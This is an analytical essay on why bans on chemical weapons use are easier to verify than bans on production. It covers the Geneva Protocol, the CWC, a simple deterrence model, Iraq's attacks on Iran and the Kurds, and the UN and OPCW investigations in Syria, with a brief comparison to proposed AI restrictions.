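# Visible Use and Hidden Production: What Chemical Weapons Restraint Shows About Bans Others Can and Cannot See Broken

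## What the chemical weapons bans cover and which breaches outsiders can see

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxicity of a chemical, whereas ordinary munitions rely on blast and metal fragments. Armies used them on a vast scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans using, developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the convention.

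Outsiders can usually see breaches of a ban on using chemical weapons more easily than breaches of a ban on producing them. A gas attack leaves victims and usually witnesses, while a government that makes gas in a guarded factory and keeps it there may leave outsiders nothing to find. It seems plausible that governments keep more reliably to a ban on use than to a ban on production, and the history of chemical weapons is long enough to test the idea. Proposals to restrict AI also divide into bans on certain uses of AI systems and bans on building certain systems at all.

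### Nerve agents, mustard and chlorine

Nerve agents include sarin, VX and the Novichok agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. They block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears away the chemical signal that makes muscles contract. When the enzyme is blocked, the signal builds up, the muscles seize and then fail, and a victim can stop breathing within minutes. These compounds have almost no civilian use, so an inspector who finds sarin in a warehouse already has strong evidence of a breach. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful purpose for the Novichok agents.

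Mustard agent, often called mustard gas although it is a liquid, burns the skin, eyes and airways. Blisters usually appear hours after contact. Mustard agent kills a smaller share of its victims than a nerve agent does, but its injuries are distinctive enough for a doctor who has seen them before to recognise.

Chlorine damages the lungs and can suffocate people who breathe enough of it, though it is far less lethal than sarin. It is also a basic industrial chemical, made by the millions of tonnes for treating water and manufacturing plastics and bleach, so a cylinder of it at a waterworks is not evidence of a weapon. To show that somebody holds chlorine as a weapon, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a munition built to release it, a written order, or a delivery that makes no sense for the stated customer. After an attack the gas disperses, and its traces in soil are much harder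 to tell from ordinary background chemistry than the breakdown products of sarin. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) described the apparent use of such a common chemical in Sudan as a disturbing precedent. The precedent is troubling partly because no one can take chlorine off the market.

### What each stage shows, and to whom

Outsiders can see almost nothing of a weapon's research stage, because a small laboratory working on a toxic compound resembles one working on a pesticide or a drug. They mostly learn of such work from people who did it. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, first made the structures of the Novichok agents public in a book in 2009. Costanzi and Koblentz recount that Western governments had known of the programme by the 1990s but kept quiet, partly to protect their sources.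 An intelligence service can thus detect a programme without anyone else learning of it.

Production needs more space, more staff and a supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make the agent. Satellites can photograph the buildings, fences and traffic, but the images don't show which chemical is in the pipes, and pesticide plants share much of their equipment with nerve agent plants. Neighbours may notice a smell or dying vegetation without knowing the cause. Inspectors who know which building to enter can take samples inside to find out what is being made.

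Storage is even harder for outsiders to detect, because a bunker full of chemical shells looks from above like a bunker full of other shells. Investigators' one advantage is that some agents leave lasting traces. The OPCW (2026) reported that in August 2025 a sample from a site Syria had never declared tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. This was months after the fall of the government that ran the weapons programme, and the result depended on a new government letting inspectors in.

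Transfers leave a paper trail of sellers, buyers, carriers and customs forms that journalists can sometimes follow. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that the French broadcaster France 24 traced documents showing that an Indian company had exported the chlorine in the Sudanese case. But countries also need chlorine to clean their water, so a record of a sale doesn't show a breach without other evidence.

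Use is the stage with the most observers. Casualties reach clinics, survivors describe smells and colours, people film the aftermath, and munition fragments stay in the ground. Laboratories can test soil, blood and urine. But a single poisoning may be mistaken for illness, and the side with the most to hide often controls the battlefield. Even so, hiding an attack would require many more people to keep silent than hiding a laboratory or a bunker, and many of them are victims.

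### The Geneva Protocol

Diplomats of the 1920s knew that manufacture would be hard to police. In 1920 the League of Nations put the question to a commission of military officers. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that the officers thought limits on peacetime production would not restrain use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. That same year, the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to do for gas than for guns. If Viviani was right, a ban on use alone could not prevent use, even if breaches were easy to see.

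The states that met in Geneva in 1925 settled for a ban on the use of poison gas, which they extended to bacteriological weapons. The Geneva Protocol entered into force in 1928 and had 146 parties by April 2025. It left every government free to develop, make and stockpile gas. It also has no verification mechanism, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary.

The wording weakened the Protocol further. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which made it a contract among its members. According to Zanders, this meant that a party attacked with gas could reply with gas, because the other side had broken the contract. It also meant that the Protocol did not restrain a party fighting a state that had never joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments stated these limits in reservations when they ratified. In practice, the Protocol was a promise not to use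 gas first, backed by stockpiles that every party was entitled to keep.

Under that arrangement, fear of retaliation in kind can restrain an army where a legal text would not, but it does not protect an opponent without gas of its own. Later practice closed some of the gaps. Most parties with reservations have withdrawn them, and most governments and legal scholars now regard the ban as customary law that binds every state. In 1987 the Protocol also gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for a standing mechanism to investigate alleged attacks.

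### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Each member of the CWC, which opened for signature in 1993, undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Because of this phrase, a member attacked with gas may not retaliate with gas, even if the attacker has not joined the treaty. Members must also destroy any chemical weapons and production plants they have.

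The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. A list of chemicals would have to include chlorine, which also has peaceful uses, and would miss new agents. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, all toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for purposes the treaty permits and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count as weapons, even when empty.

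The limit on types and quantities gives inspectors something they can measure without having to know the owner's intentions. A defence laboratory may keep a little sarin for testing gas masks, but it cannot plausibly need tonnes. The test is weaker for chlorine, because holding a large quantity is normal. The criterion also covers chemicals that no one has thought of yet. Novichok agents were illegal as weapons from the day the treaty took effect, long before members added them to its lists in 2019.

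Those lists, the three schedules, decide what governments must report and what inspectors check. They do not decide what is legal.

- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses apart from weapons, and their precursors. It carries the strictest limits.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals with weapons potential that industry uses in smaller quantities.
- Schedule 3 holds those that industry uses on a large scale.

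Chlorine is on none of the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz also note that laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, are exempt from declaration and inspection. Without such a threshold, inspectors would have had to visit a great many hospitals and universities.

Verification starts with each member declaring its weapons, past production plants and relevant industry to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. The OPCW planned 200 routine industry inspections for 2025, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic. Routine inspections can catch false entries in a declaration, but they do not give inspectors access to sites the government left out.

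The treaty's stronger tool for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any member may demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may shield unrelated secrets, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must grant access inside the site's perimeter. That is enough time to move some things, but probably not to remove every trace of production from a plant.

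No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the CWC took effect, though there have been opportunities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites, and Human Rights Watch called for one in Sudan in 2025. Governments seem to prefer quieter methods. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, warned in the early 2000s that Washington might request challenge inspections, but he also praised the treaty's provisions for private consultation, which had led to several visits by invitation. A state that publicly demands an inspection may reveal what its intelligence services know, and if inspectors find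 nothing, the result will look almost like proof of the suspect's innocence.

Allegations that chemical weapons were used have their own procedure, which investigators have followed repeatedly. A team interviews witnesses and collects environmental and medical samples, which go to a network of outside laboratories. Laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay in the network, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Inspectors investigating alleged use start from a known place and date, which they lack when they look for a hidden factory.

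All of these tools cost money, and at the end of 2026 the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full contribution (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and work on destroying banned munitions in Syria may stop. During such a pause, inspectors would not visit a hidden stockpile, though an attack would still produce patients and videos.

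The system worked for the weapons that governments declared. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. With that, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, 72,304.34 tonnes in all. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight states had declared stockpiles, and the last item destroyed was a rocket filled with sarin.

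However, the figure covers only what governments declared. Four countries were still outside the treaty in 2023 and had declared nothing. Syria was a member, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stock in 2014 (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Inspectors were still confirming finds there in 2026.

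### Four questions to ask of a breach

A breach can be visible in one sense and not in another, so comparing cases requires four separate questions. Did anyone outside the responsible group learn that the act took place (detection)? Did they recognise it as a breach rather than an accident, an illness or a lawful activity? Did someone establish who did it, to a stated standard of proof, in a way that other governments accepted (attribution)? Did anyone respond in a way that left the offender worse off?

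Sudan shows how much the answers can differ. Its army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. Former OPCW officials separately interviewed two witnesses, who described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects, and then strange emissions and smells. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that about 20 workers developed breathing trouble. The case for detection is therefore fairly strong, since people outside the country know that something happened.

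Outsiders are less certain to recognize an attack as chemical. The former officials spoke to eight witnesses in Nairobi and judged their accounts credible and consistent, but they could not identify the substance and did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Records from the refinery's clinic might help, if the clinic kept them. Attribution has so far come mainly from the United States, which determined in April 2025 that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It had earlier sanctioned the army's commander over the allegation without publishing its evidence. Sudan denies the charge and complains that the United States bypassed the OPCW.

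The American determination led to limits on exports to Sudan and on its access to US government credit. In November 2026, OPCW members approved a new group of African states for the Executive Council that did not include Sudan. The omission may have been a rebuke, but Rwanda lost its seat in the same vote, and ordinary rotation would explain both.

The alleged production came to light later than the alleged attacks, through leaked documents. In September 2026 the Washington Post described documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, two sites for making and testing them, and chlorine shipments originally meant for civilian use. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the documents. More than two dozen specialists found them credible, but cautioned that proof would require access to the sites and to witnesses. If the documents are genuine, two years of journalism about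 dead plants and coughing refinery workers had not exposed the stockpile.

### When a breach pays

The four questions fit into a simple condition. Suppose a leader weighs a breach by its expected consequences. It pays when

B > d × a × r × C

where B is the benefit of the breach and C is the cost that other states impose if they respond. The chance that outsiders detect the act is d. The chance that, once they have detected it, other governments accept both that it was a breach and who committed it is a, so this term covers recognition as well as attribution. The chance of a response after that is r. Because the three chances multiply, a low value for any one of them drags down the whole product, however high the other two are.

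The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the condition behaves. Set the cost of a response at 100 units.

| Breach | Detection | Accepted attribution | Response | Product | Pays if the benefit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 0.20 | 20 units |
| Hidden production | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | about 0.05 | 5 units |
| Use, with a weak response | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | about 0.03 | 3 units |

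Production is easier to attribute than use because a plant has an owner and stands on somebody's territory, whereas both sides in a war can blame each other for an attack. But use is easier to detect, and this difference matters more. A leader who expects to gain 10 units from either breach would therefore make the weapon but not use it.

Two of the table's simplifications matter. First, the relevant chances are the ones the leader believes in, and leaders can be badly wrong about them. Second, the table treats 0.2 as the chance of detecting a programme over its whole life. If 0.2 were instead the chance in each year, independent of the years before, the chance of detection over five years would be about 0.67 and the product about 0.18, nearly the figure for use. A production ban is weakest against programmes that are short, small or already finished.

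The last row of the table bears most on the argument that visible bans hold better. Detection and attribution are as good as in the first row, but the chance of a response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05, and the leader with 10 units to gain now attacks openly. The advantage of visibility is already gone when the chance of a response to use falls to about 0.08 and the chance for production is still 0.3. At that point, an attack is deterred no better than a secret factory. A response that is just as likely but penalises the offender less has the same effect. If the penalty for being caught using the weapon falls from 100 units to 25, an attack becomes worthwhile at a benefit of about 5 units or more.

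## Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran, 1983–1988

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Its president, Saddam Hussein, expected a quick victory, according to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, one of a series of articles on Iraqi records. By the summer of 1982 Iran had pushed the invaders back and was sending massed infantry across the border, and the Iraqi army turned to gas to stop them. Iran had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1929 and Iraq since 1931.

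Iran dates the first chemical attacks to January 1981, but independent reports appeared only a year and a half later, as Zanders notes in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. The attacks increased sharply in the second half of 1983, when Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard agent on Iranian troops in the northern mountains. In March 1984 Iraq also began using tabun, becoming the first state known to have used a nerve agent in battle.

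By 1988 Iraq was using nerve agent and mustard in its own offensives, including the recapture of the Faw peninsula in April and of the Majnoon islands on 25 June. An Iranian medical chief told UN specialists that the shelling around Majnoon had begun before dawn and lasted about two hours. According to the United Nations' July report, *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1988), Iranian doctors and patients put the number affected on the islands at 2,000, but the specialists could still reach only two of them.

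There is no reliable total of Iranian casualties from Iraq's chemical attacks. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007) records that in April 1987 Iran's foreign minister counted at least 262 dead and 27,309 injured in more than 196 attacks. Later estimates of Iranian casualties range from about 50,000, a US intelligence figure, to more than 100,000. Estimates of deaths range from a few thousand to 20,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the count includes people who fell ill or died years later from lung damage.

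### The first UN mission

Iran complained to the United Nations on 3 November 1983. Iraq wanted the UN to deal with the war as a whole and opposed a separate inquiry into gas. Meanwhile Iran had sent some of its wounded abroad, where, according to press reports, doctors had not ruled out chemical weapons. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar then sent four specialists to Iran on his own authority: the Swedish chemist Gustav Andersson, the Spanish army doctor Manuel Dominguez, the Australian defence scientist Peter Dunn and the Swiss colonel Ulrich Imobersteg.

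The United Nations' *Report of the specialists appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) details the evidence the specialists gathered during six days in Iran in March 1984. At two bombed sites near the front, they found bombs with casings too thin to make good explosive weapons. They watched Iranian volunteers draw a dark, oily liquid from one unexploded bomb and packed the samples themselves. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both identified mustard agent. The specialists also examined 41 living casualties and 12 bodies. One of the living, a bomb disposal technician, had a burn on his forearm where a drop from an unexploded bomb had landed, which linked the liquid in the bombs to the blisters seen in the hospitals.

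The evidence for tabun was weaker. On 18 March, the day before the team left, Iranian officials showed the specialists liquid they said came from a bomb dropped at Jofair the previous day. When the specialists asked to see pieces of the bomb, the Iranians said there was no time to fetch them. The sample could have been planted, but six patients from the same attack had symptoms of nerve agent poisoning, such as tremors and pinpoint pupils, and hospital tests reportedly showed very low acetylcholinesterase levels in two of them. Some pesticides can cause the same symptoms, but both laboratories identified tabun itself.

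The four men concluded unanimously that chemical bombs had been used in Iran. They did not say who had used them, because Pérez de Cuéllar had asked only whether such weapons had been used and, if so, what type and to what extent. Iraq suggested that Iran had fabricated the evidence.

### Two years to name Iraq

On 30 March 1984 the Security Council's president issued a statement that condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not say who had used them. Declassified US records help explain why. The day before, the Iraqi diplomat Nizar Hamdoon had told the State Department that Iraq would prefer a statement to a resolution and wanted no country identified as responsible. The American official he met said Washington could accept this if the Council agreed.

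A year later Dominguez examined Iranian soldiers in hospitals in Ghent, Recklinghausen and London and again found mustard injuries, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*. On 25 April 1985 the members of the UN Security Council said they were "appalled" that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian soldiers, but again did not accuse Iraq.

The United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986), which covers the mission of February and March 1986, describes bomb craters near Abadan where a hand-held detector still registered mustard vapour two weeks after the reported attacks, despite heavy rain. Soil from a field hospital bombed the previous day and hair from one of the victims also contained mustard agent. Dominguez examined 40 patients closely, and the team saw more than 700 in all.

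Testimony from Iraqis led the team to name the attacker. Nine wounded Iraqi soldiers in a Tehran hospital described how they had been gassed, and nearly all blamed bombs from Iraqi aircraft. A captured Iraqi pilot said he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs. His description of the bombs' colour, shape, markings and weight matched the ones the team had handled in 1984. That match is stronger evidence than the team's belief that he spoke freely, because prisoners have reasons to please their captors. The team concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces on many occasions.

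On 21 March 1986, exactly two years after the specialists signed their first report, the members of the UN Security Council endorsed the finding that chemical weapons "on many occasions have been used by Iraqi forces against Iranian forces". The Council named Iraq only in a statement by its president. In Resolution 582, a month earlier, it had deplored the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them, and its later wartime resolutions didn't identify the user either.

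In 1987 the specialists visited Iran and Iraq. They again found that Iraqi forces had repeatedly used chemical weapons, and this time they also found many civilian victims in Iran, including a four-year-old girl who died less than two hours after they saw her. They told Pérez de Cuéllar that "technically there is little more that we can do", as CBW Events' *May 2017 selections* (2017) records. The members of the UN Security Council condemned the attacks again on 14 May, but Iraq continued them.

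### Halabja

In mid-March 1988 Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas took Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town near the border. On 16 March Iraqi aircraft bombed it with chemical weapons. Estimates of the dead usually fall between 3,200 and 5,000, nearly all of them civilians. Iran held the town and had good reason to publicize the attack, so it brought in foreign journalists. Patrick Tyler of the Washington Post saw more than 100 bodies in the streets and courtyards, and survivors told him that a warplane had dropped the gas after the Iraqi garrison had withdrawn or surrendered. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations quotes his articles at length in its *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2002), which is a partisan document, though the reporting it quotes was not Iran's.

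Other Kurds had died with far fewer witnesses. In April 1987 Iraqi aircraft gassed villages such as Balisan, in Iraqi-controlled territory. According to CBW Events, rumours circulated that that spring's UN mission had met injured Iraqi Kurds but left them out of its report because they were outside its remit. Outsiders can thus know little about a government's attack on its own citizens, even when hundreds of people have seen it.

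The UN's response to Halabja was small. Pérez de Cuéllar sent only Dominguez, who examined 66 people in Iran and 39 Iraqi soldiers in Baghdad and never visited the town. The United Nations' April report, *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1988), recorded mustard injuries in 62 of the people in Iran and symptoms of nerve agent exposure in the other four, two of whom had been in Halabja on 16 March. The soldiers also had mustard injuries, but said they were exposed on 30 and 31 March, two weeks after the massacre. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported Dominguez's conclusion that chemical weapons had been used in both countries, and that Pérez de Cuéllar declined to say who had used them.

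A week after the attack on Halabja, a State Department spokesman condemned Iraq but added that Iran might also have fired chemical shells. That suggestion grew into a theory that Iranian cyanide had killed many of the victims. The Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* still describes Halabja as a town caught in crossfire, and cites a 1990 Pentagon reconstruction that reportedly attributed more than 50 chemical bombs and shells to Iran.

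The theory that cyanide implicated Iran was weak from the start. The UN specialists had pointed out in 1986 that tabun can give off hydrogen cyanide when a bomb explodes, so signs of cyanide poisoning were compatible with an Iraqi nerve agent. Dominguez looked into reports of cyanide in 1988 but could not confirm them. Zanders reports in The Trench that Iraq also had equipment suitable for filling cyanide munitions. If so, cyanide would not have been evidence against Iran. The theory also requires Iran to have gassed a town that its own troops had just entered.

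Iraqi state files removed most of the remaining doubt about who attacked Halabja. Kurdish parties seized about 18 tonnes of these documents in the uprising of 1991, and Human Rights Watch spent years studying them. Joost Hiltermann, who directed that work, concluded from the files, declassified US documents and interviews that Iraq had carried out the attack. He also found that the State Department had instructed its diplomats to say that Iran shared the blame. The Wilson Center's *Part I* reports that a former CIA analyst who had helped originate the claim of Iranian guilt repeated it as late as 2003, as an argument against invading Iraq. In January 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin and the commander of the campaign against the Kurds, to death for the attack.

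Al-Majid expected outsiders to do nothing even if they found out about chemical attacks on the Kurds. In one of the captured recordings, from 1987 or 1988, he told party officials he would kill the Kurds with chemical weapons, asked who was going to say anything, and dismissed the international community with an obscenity.

The Council's next steps gave him little reason to change his mind. In Resolution 612, on 9 May 1988, it told both sides to "refrain from the future use of chemical weapons" and asked all states to control exports of the relevant chemicals to them. By July the UN specialists were reporting more frequent attacks. In *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)*, adopted on 26 August, six days after the ceasefire, the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons, noted that attacks on Iranians had become "more intense and frequent", and promised for the first time to consider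 measures against any future user.

Iraqi aircraft had begun gassing Kurdish villages near the Turkish border the day before. More than 65,000 people fled to Turkey, where staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1988) spoke to several hundred witnesses. Iraq and Turkey refused to admit a UN team. Four years later, investigators dug soil from bomb craters at one of the villages, Birjinni, and British chemists found breakdown products of mustard agent and sarin in it. The Security Council took no measures against Iraq over these attacks.

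### Did Iran use gas too?

Iran had a motive to retaliate in kind, and in February 1986 it hinted that it might do so unless the UN stopped the Iraqi attacks. By the end of the war it had a chemical weapons programme of its own. After joining the CWC, it acknowledged that it had built up a capability late in the war, but it has always denied using it.

The main evidence that Iran also used chemical weapons is that Iraqi soldiers suffered gas injuries. The 1987 mission found mustard burns among them, and lung damage possibly caused by phosgene, an industrial gas that armies used in the First World War. Iraq blamed an Iranian attack, while Iran said the wind had blown Iraqi phosgene back. The specialists could not determine the source. If the nine patients of 1986 told the truth, Iraqi forces had hit their own men with chemical weapons before.

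Iraqi intelligence files offer a better clue, describing a captured Iranian mortar shell containing mustard agent whose composition differed from Iraq's own, according to the Wilson Center's *Part III*. UN specialists who examined such shells in July 1988 reached no firm conclusion. Their detector indicated a blister agent in the crates, but laboratory analysis of liquid from one shell found no chemical warfare agent, and they saw only nine patients. Iran may well have experimented with a few mustard shells, but nothing in the record suggests that it used gas on anything like Iraq's scale. Use that limited may never be detected in a war where gas is already common.

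### The factory at Al Muthanna

In May 1984 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) considered one Iraqi gas attack conclusively verified, but it could not tell whether Iraq had made its chemical weapons or bought them (*Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War*, 1984). Iraq was in fact making them at a large complex in the desert northwest of Baghdad, which it called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production and which later became known as Al Muthanna.

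The name was plausible because pesticide and nerve agent plants share much of their equipment. West German companies supplied much of the plant, and traders in several Western countries supplied chemicals that had legitimate uses. A customs officer who inspected one of these shipments would have seen an ordinary industrial product with a plausible customer. Some suppliers probably believed the cover story, and others preferred not to ask. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, who shipped hundreds of tonnes of a chemical needed for mustard agent, said he had thought it was for the textile industry. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, about two decades after his first deliveries.

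Some governments knew far more than the public. On 1 November 1983 Jonathan Howe, a senior State Department official, told Secretary of State George Shultz in a memo, since declassified, that Iraq was using chemical weapons and had acquired the means to produce them, mainly from Western firms. Washington therefore knew about the production programme two days before Iran first complained to the UN, and more than four months before the specialists collected their samples.

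Guthrie records that in April 1987, when Iraq was about to receive UN specialists for the first time, Iran asked that they also inspect Iraq's chemical weapons plants and offered to supply the locations. No UN inspector entered the plant at Al Muthanna until after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no legal duty to open it, because the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production. The case therefore shows how hard production was to see, but it provides little evidence about whether governments would have complied with a ban on it.

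In April 1991 the Security Council imposed such a ban on Iraq alone, making the surrender of its chemical weapons a condition of the ceasefire. UN inspectors then supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty munitions, some 690 tonnes of agent and over 3,000 tonnes of precursors. Iraq still deceived the inspectors, even though they had rights of access that no previous inspectors had been given. It first admitted only to laboratory research on VX, the most toxic of its nerve agents. It admitted making 3.9 tonnes after inspectors had gathered contrary evidence and Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, had defected in August 1995. The concealment also left gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons, which contributed to the mistaken claims in 2003 that it still had stockpiles.

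### Why nobody stopped Iraq, and what changed afterwards

Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, blames other governments for their inaction, and the diplomatic record supports him. The Soviet Union and France were Iraq's main arms suppliers. The United States restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984, eight months after the UN had confirmed the use of mustard and tabun. Declassified CIA files and the recollections of Rick Francona, a retired US air force officer, indicate that in 1988 the United States gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions, knowing that Iraq would probably attack them with gas. All three governments feared an Iranian victory more than the erosion of the Geneva Protocol. In terms of the condition set out earlier, detection was almost certain by 1984 and attribution by 1986, but the chance of a serious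 response stayed close to zero.

On a more hopeful reading, the evidence gathered during the war led to restraint later. Several governments began to restrict exports of precursors in 1984, after the first UN report. Their lists differed, so a trader could buy a chemical restricted in one country from another that did not restrict it. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together in Brussels to align their controls. The resulting informal arrangement, the Australia Group, still coordinates export rules for chemicals and equipment that can be used in weapons programmes. It did not stop Iraq, whose output was higher at the end of the war than when the group first met, but it probably made another plant like Al Muthanna harder to equip.

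The UN's standing procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks also came out of this war. In March 1985 the Council's president asked Pérez de Cuéllar whether he could arrange rapid inquiries, and in May he replied that he would call on the 1984 team again. The General Assembly turned this improvised arrangement into the Secretary-General's Mechanism in November 1987, and the Council backed it in Resolution 620. Speed mattered because evidence could disappear. In July 1988 the specialists worked in temperatures of up to 50 degrees, and the heat had dispersed any nerve agent before they reached the site, so they could confirm it only from the patients.

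In January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called for a treaty banning chemical weapons altogether, but did not name Iraq. Negotiators finished the CWC in 1992. The Iran–Iraq war surely helped them, but so did the end of the Cold War, a 1990 US–Soviet agreement to destroy most of their stockpiles, and the experience of Western troops who had just faced an Iraqi army armed with gas. It is hard to say how much the evidence from Iran contributed. Still, visible attacks led governments to restrict the supply and production of chemical weapons, much as Viviani had argued in 1920 they would have to.

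Iraq's behaviour in 1991 suggests that a credible threat could deter chemical attacks. Iraq had thousands of chemical munitions when the US-led coalition attacked in January, and American leaders had warned it of severe consequences if it used them. It did not use them against coalition troops, although the speed of its defeat may have mattered as much as the warning. In March, with the coalition army still in southern Iraq, the government faced a Shia uprising. The world learned only in 2004 that helicopters had dropped sarin bombs on the rebels, after former Iraqi officials told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country following the 2003 invasion. Most of the bombs seem to have failed. The officials had ruled out mustard agent because its lasting traces might have given them away.

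## How investigators proved attacks in Syria and named those responsible

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, in the third year of Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area, killing hundreds of people. A United Nations team had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate older allegations of chemical attacks elsewhere in Syria, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told it to deal with Ghouta first. Few investigators of a chemical attack have started so close to the scene, but this team had no authority to say who had fired the rockets.

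### The UN mission to Ghouta

The Syrian government and the rebels agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. The United Nations (2013) reported that an unidentified sniper fired on the inspectors' convoy on the first day, but the inspectors still spent two hours in Moadamiyah. They spent another five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August. In that time they took statements from more than 50 survivors, medical workers and rescuers, collected 30 environmental samples and examined 36 patients. Two brothers said they were the only survivors among 40 family members who had lived in one building.

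Thirty-four of the patients gave blood. One laboratory found evidence of sarin exposure in 29 of the samples and another found it in 31. The share is high partly because the inspectors had asked for people with severe symptoms, so it does not show how many residents the gas reached. Local doctors had chosen the 80 candidates, and a rebel leader had taken charge of the inspectors' movements. These arrangements might have allowed someone to coach the witnesses, but coaching would not explain the blood results.

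The inspectors also measured and photographed the rockets, and most of those they sampled had traces of sarin. The team acknowledged that people had handled or moved some of the fragments before it arrived, but craters and damaged walls were harder to move or alter. Those in Zamalka and Ein Tarma suggested that the rockets had come from the northwest. Anyone with a map of the front lines could use that direction to start looking for the launch site.

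On 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack, the United Nations published the team's finding of "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin into the three suburbs. The team's mandate covered only the facts of use, so it did not say who was responsible. By then the United States had threatened to bomb Syria over the attack, and Syria had acceded to the CWC.

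### Why one team asked what happened and another asked who did it

The four specialists who went to Iran in 1984 had also been limited to finding out whether chemical weapons were used, not who used them. A government that denies an attack can still admit inspectors under this limit, but it has much more reason to keep them out if they may go on to accuse it. The limit also separates a question that laboratory tests can largely settle from one that requires flight data, intelligence and knowledge of the battlefield. The drawback is that investigators may prove an attack without anyone being officially named as responsible.

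The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Syria, to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. This limit affected how the FFM worked as well as what it could conclude. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the northwest. The OPCW (2017) decided not to send inspectors to the town because nobody disputed that sarin or something like it had been present, and a visit would add too little evidence to justify the danger. A team trying to identify the attacker would have had more reason to examine the crater, which somebody later filled with concrete.

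In August 2015, the Security Council created a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), to name those responsible. The UN and the OPCW ran it together. According to the JIM's *Seventh report* (2017), it could identify individuals, groups or governments as perpetrators, organisers or sponsors of an attack, but only after the FFM had found that the attack had occurred or was likely to have occurred. It could not compel anyone to hand over documents or give evidence.

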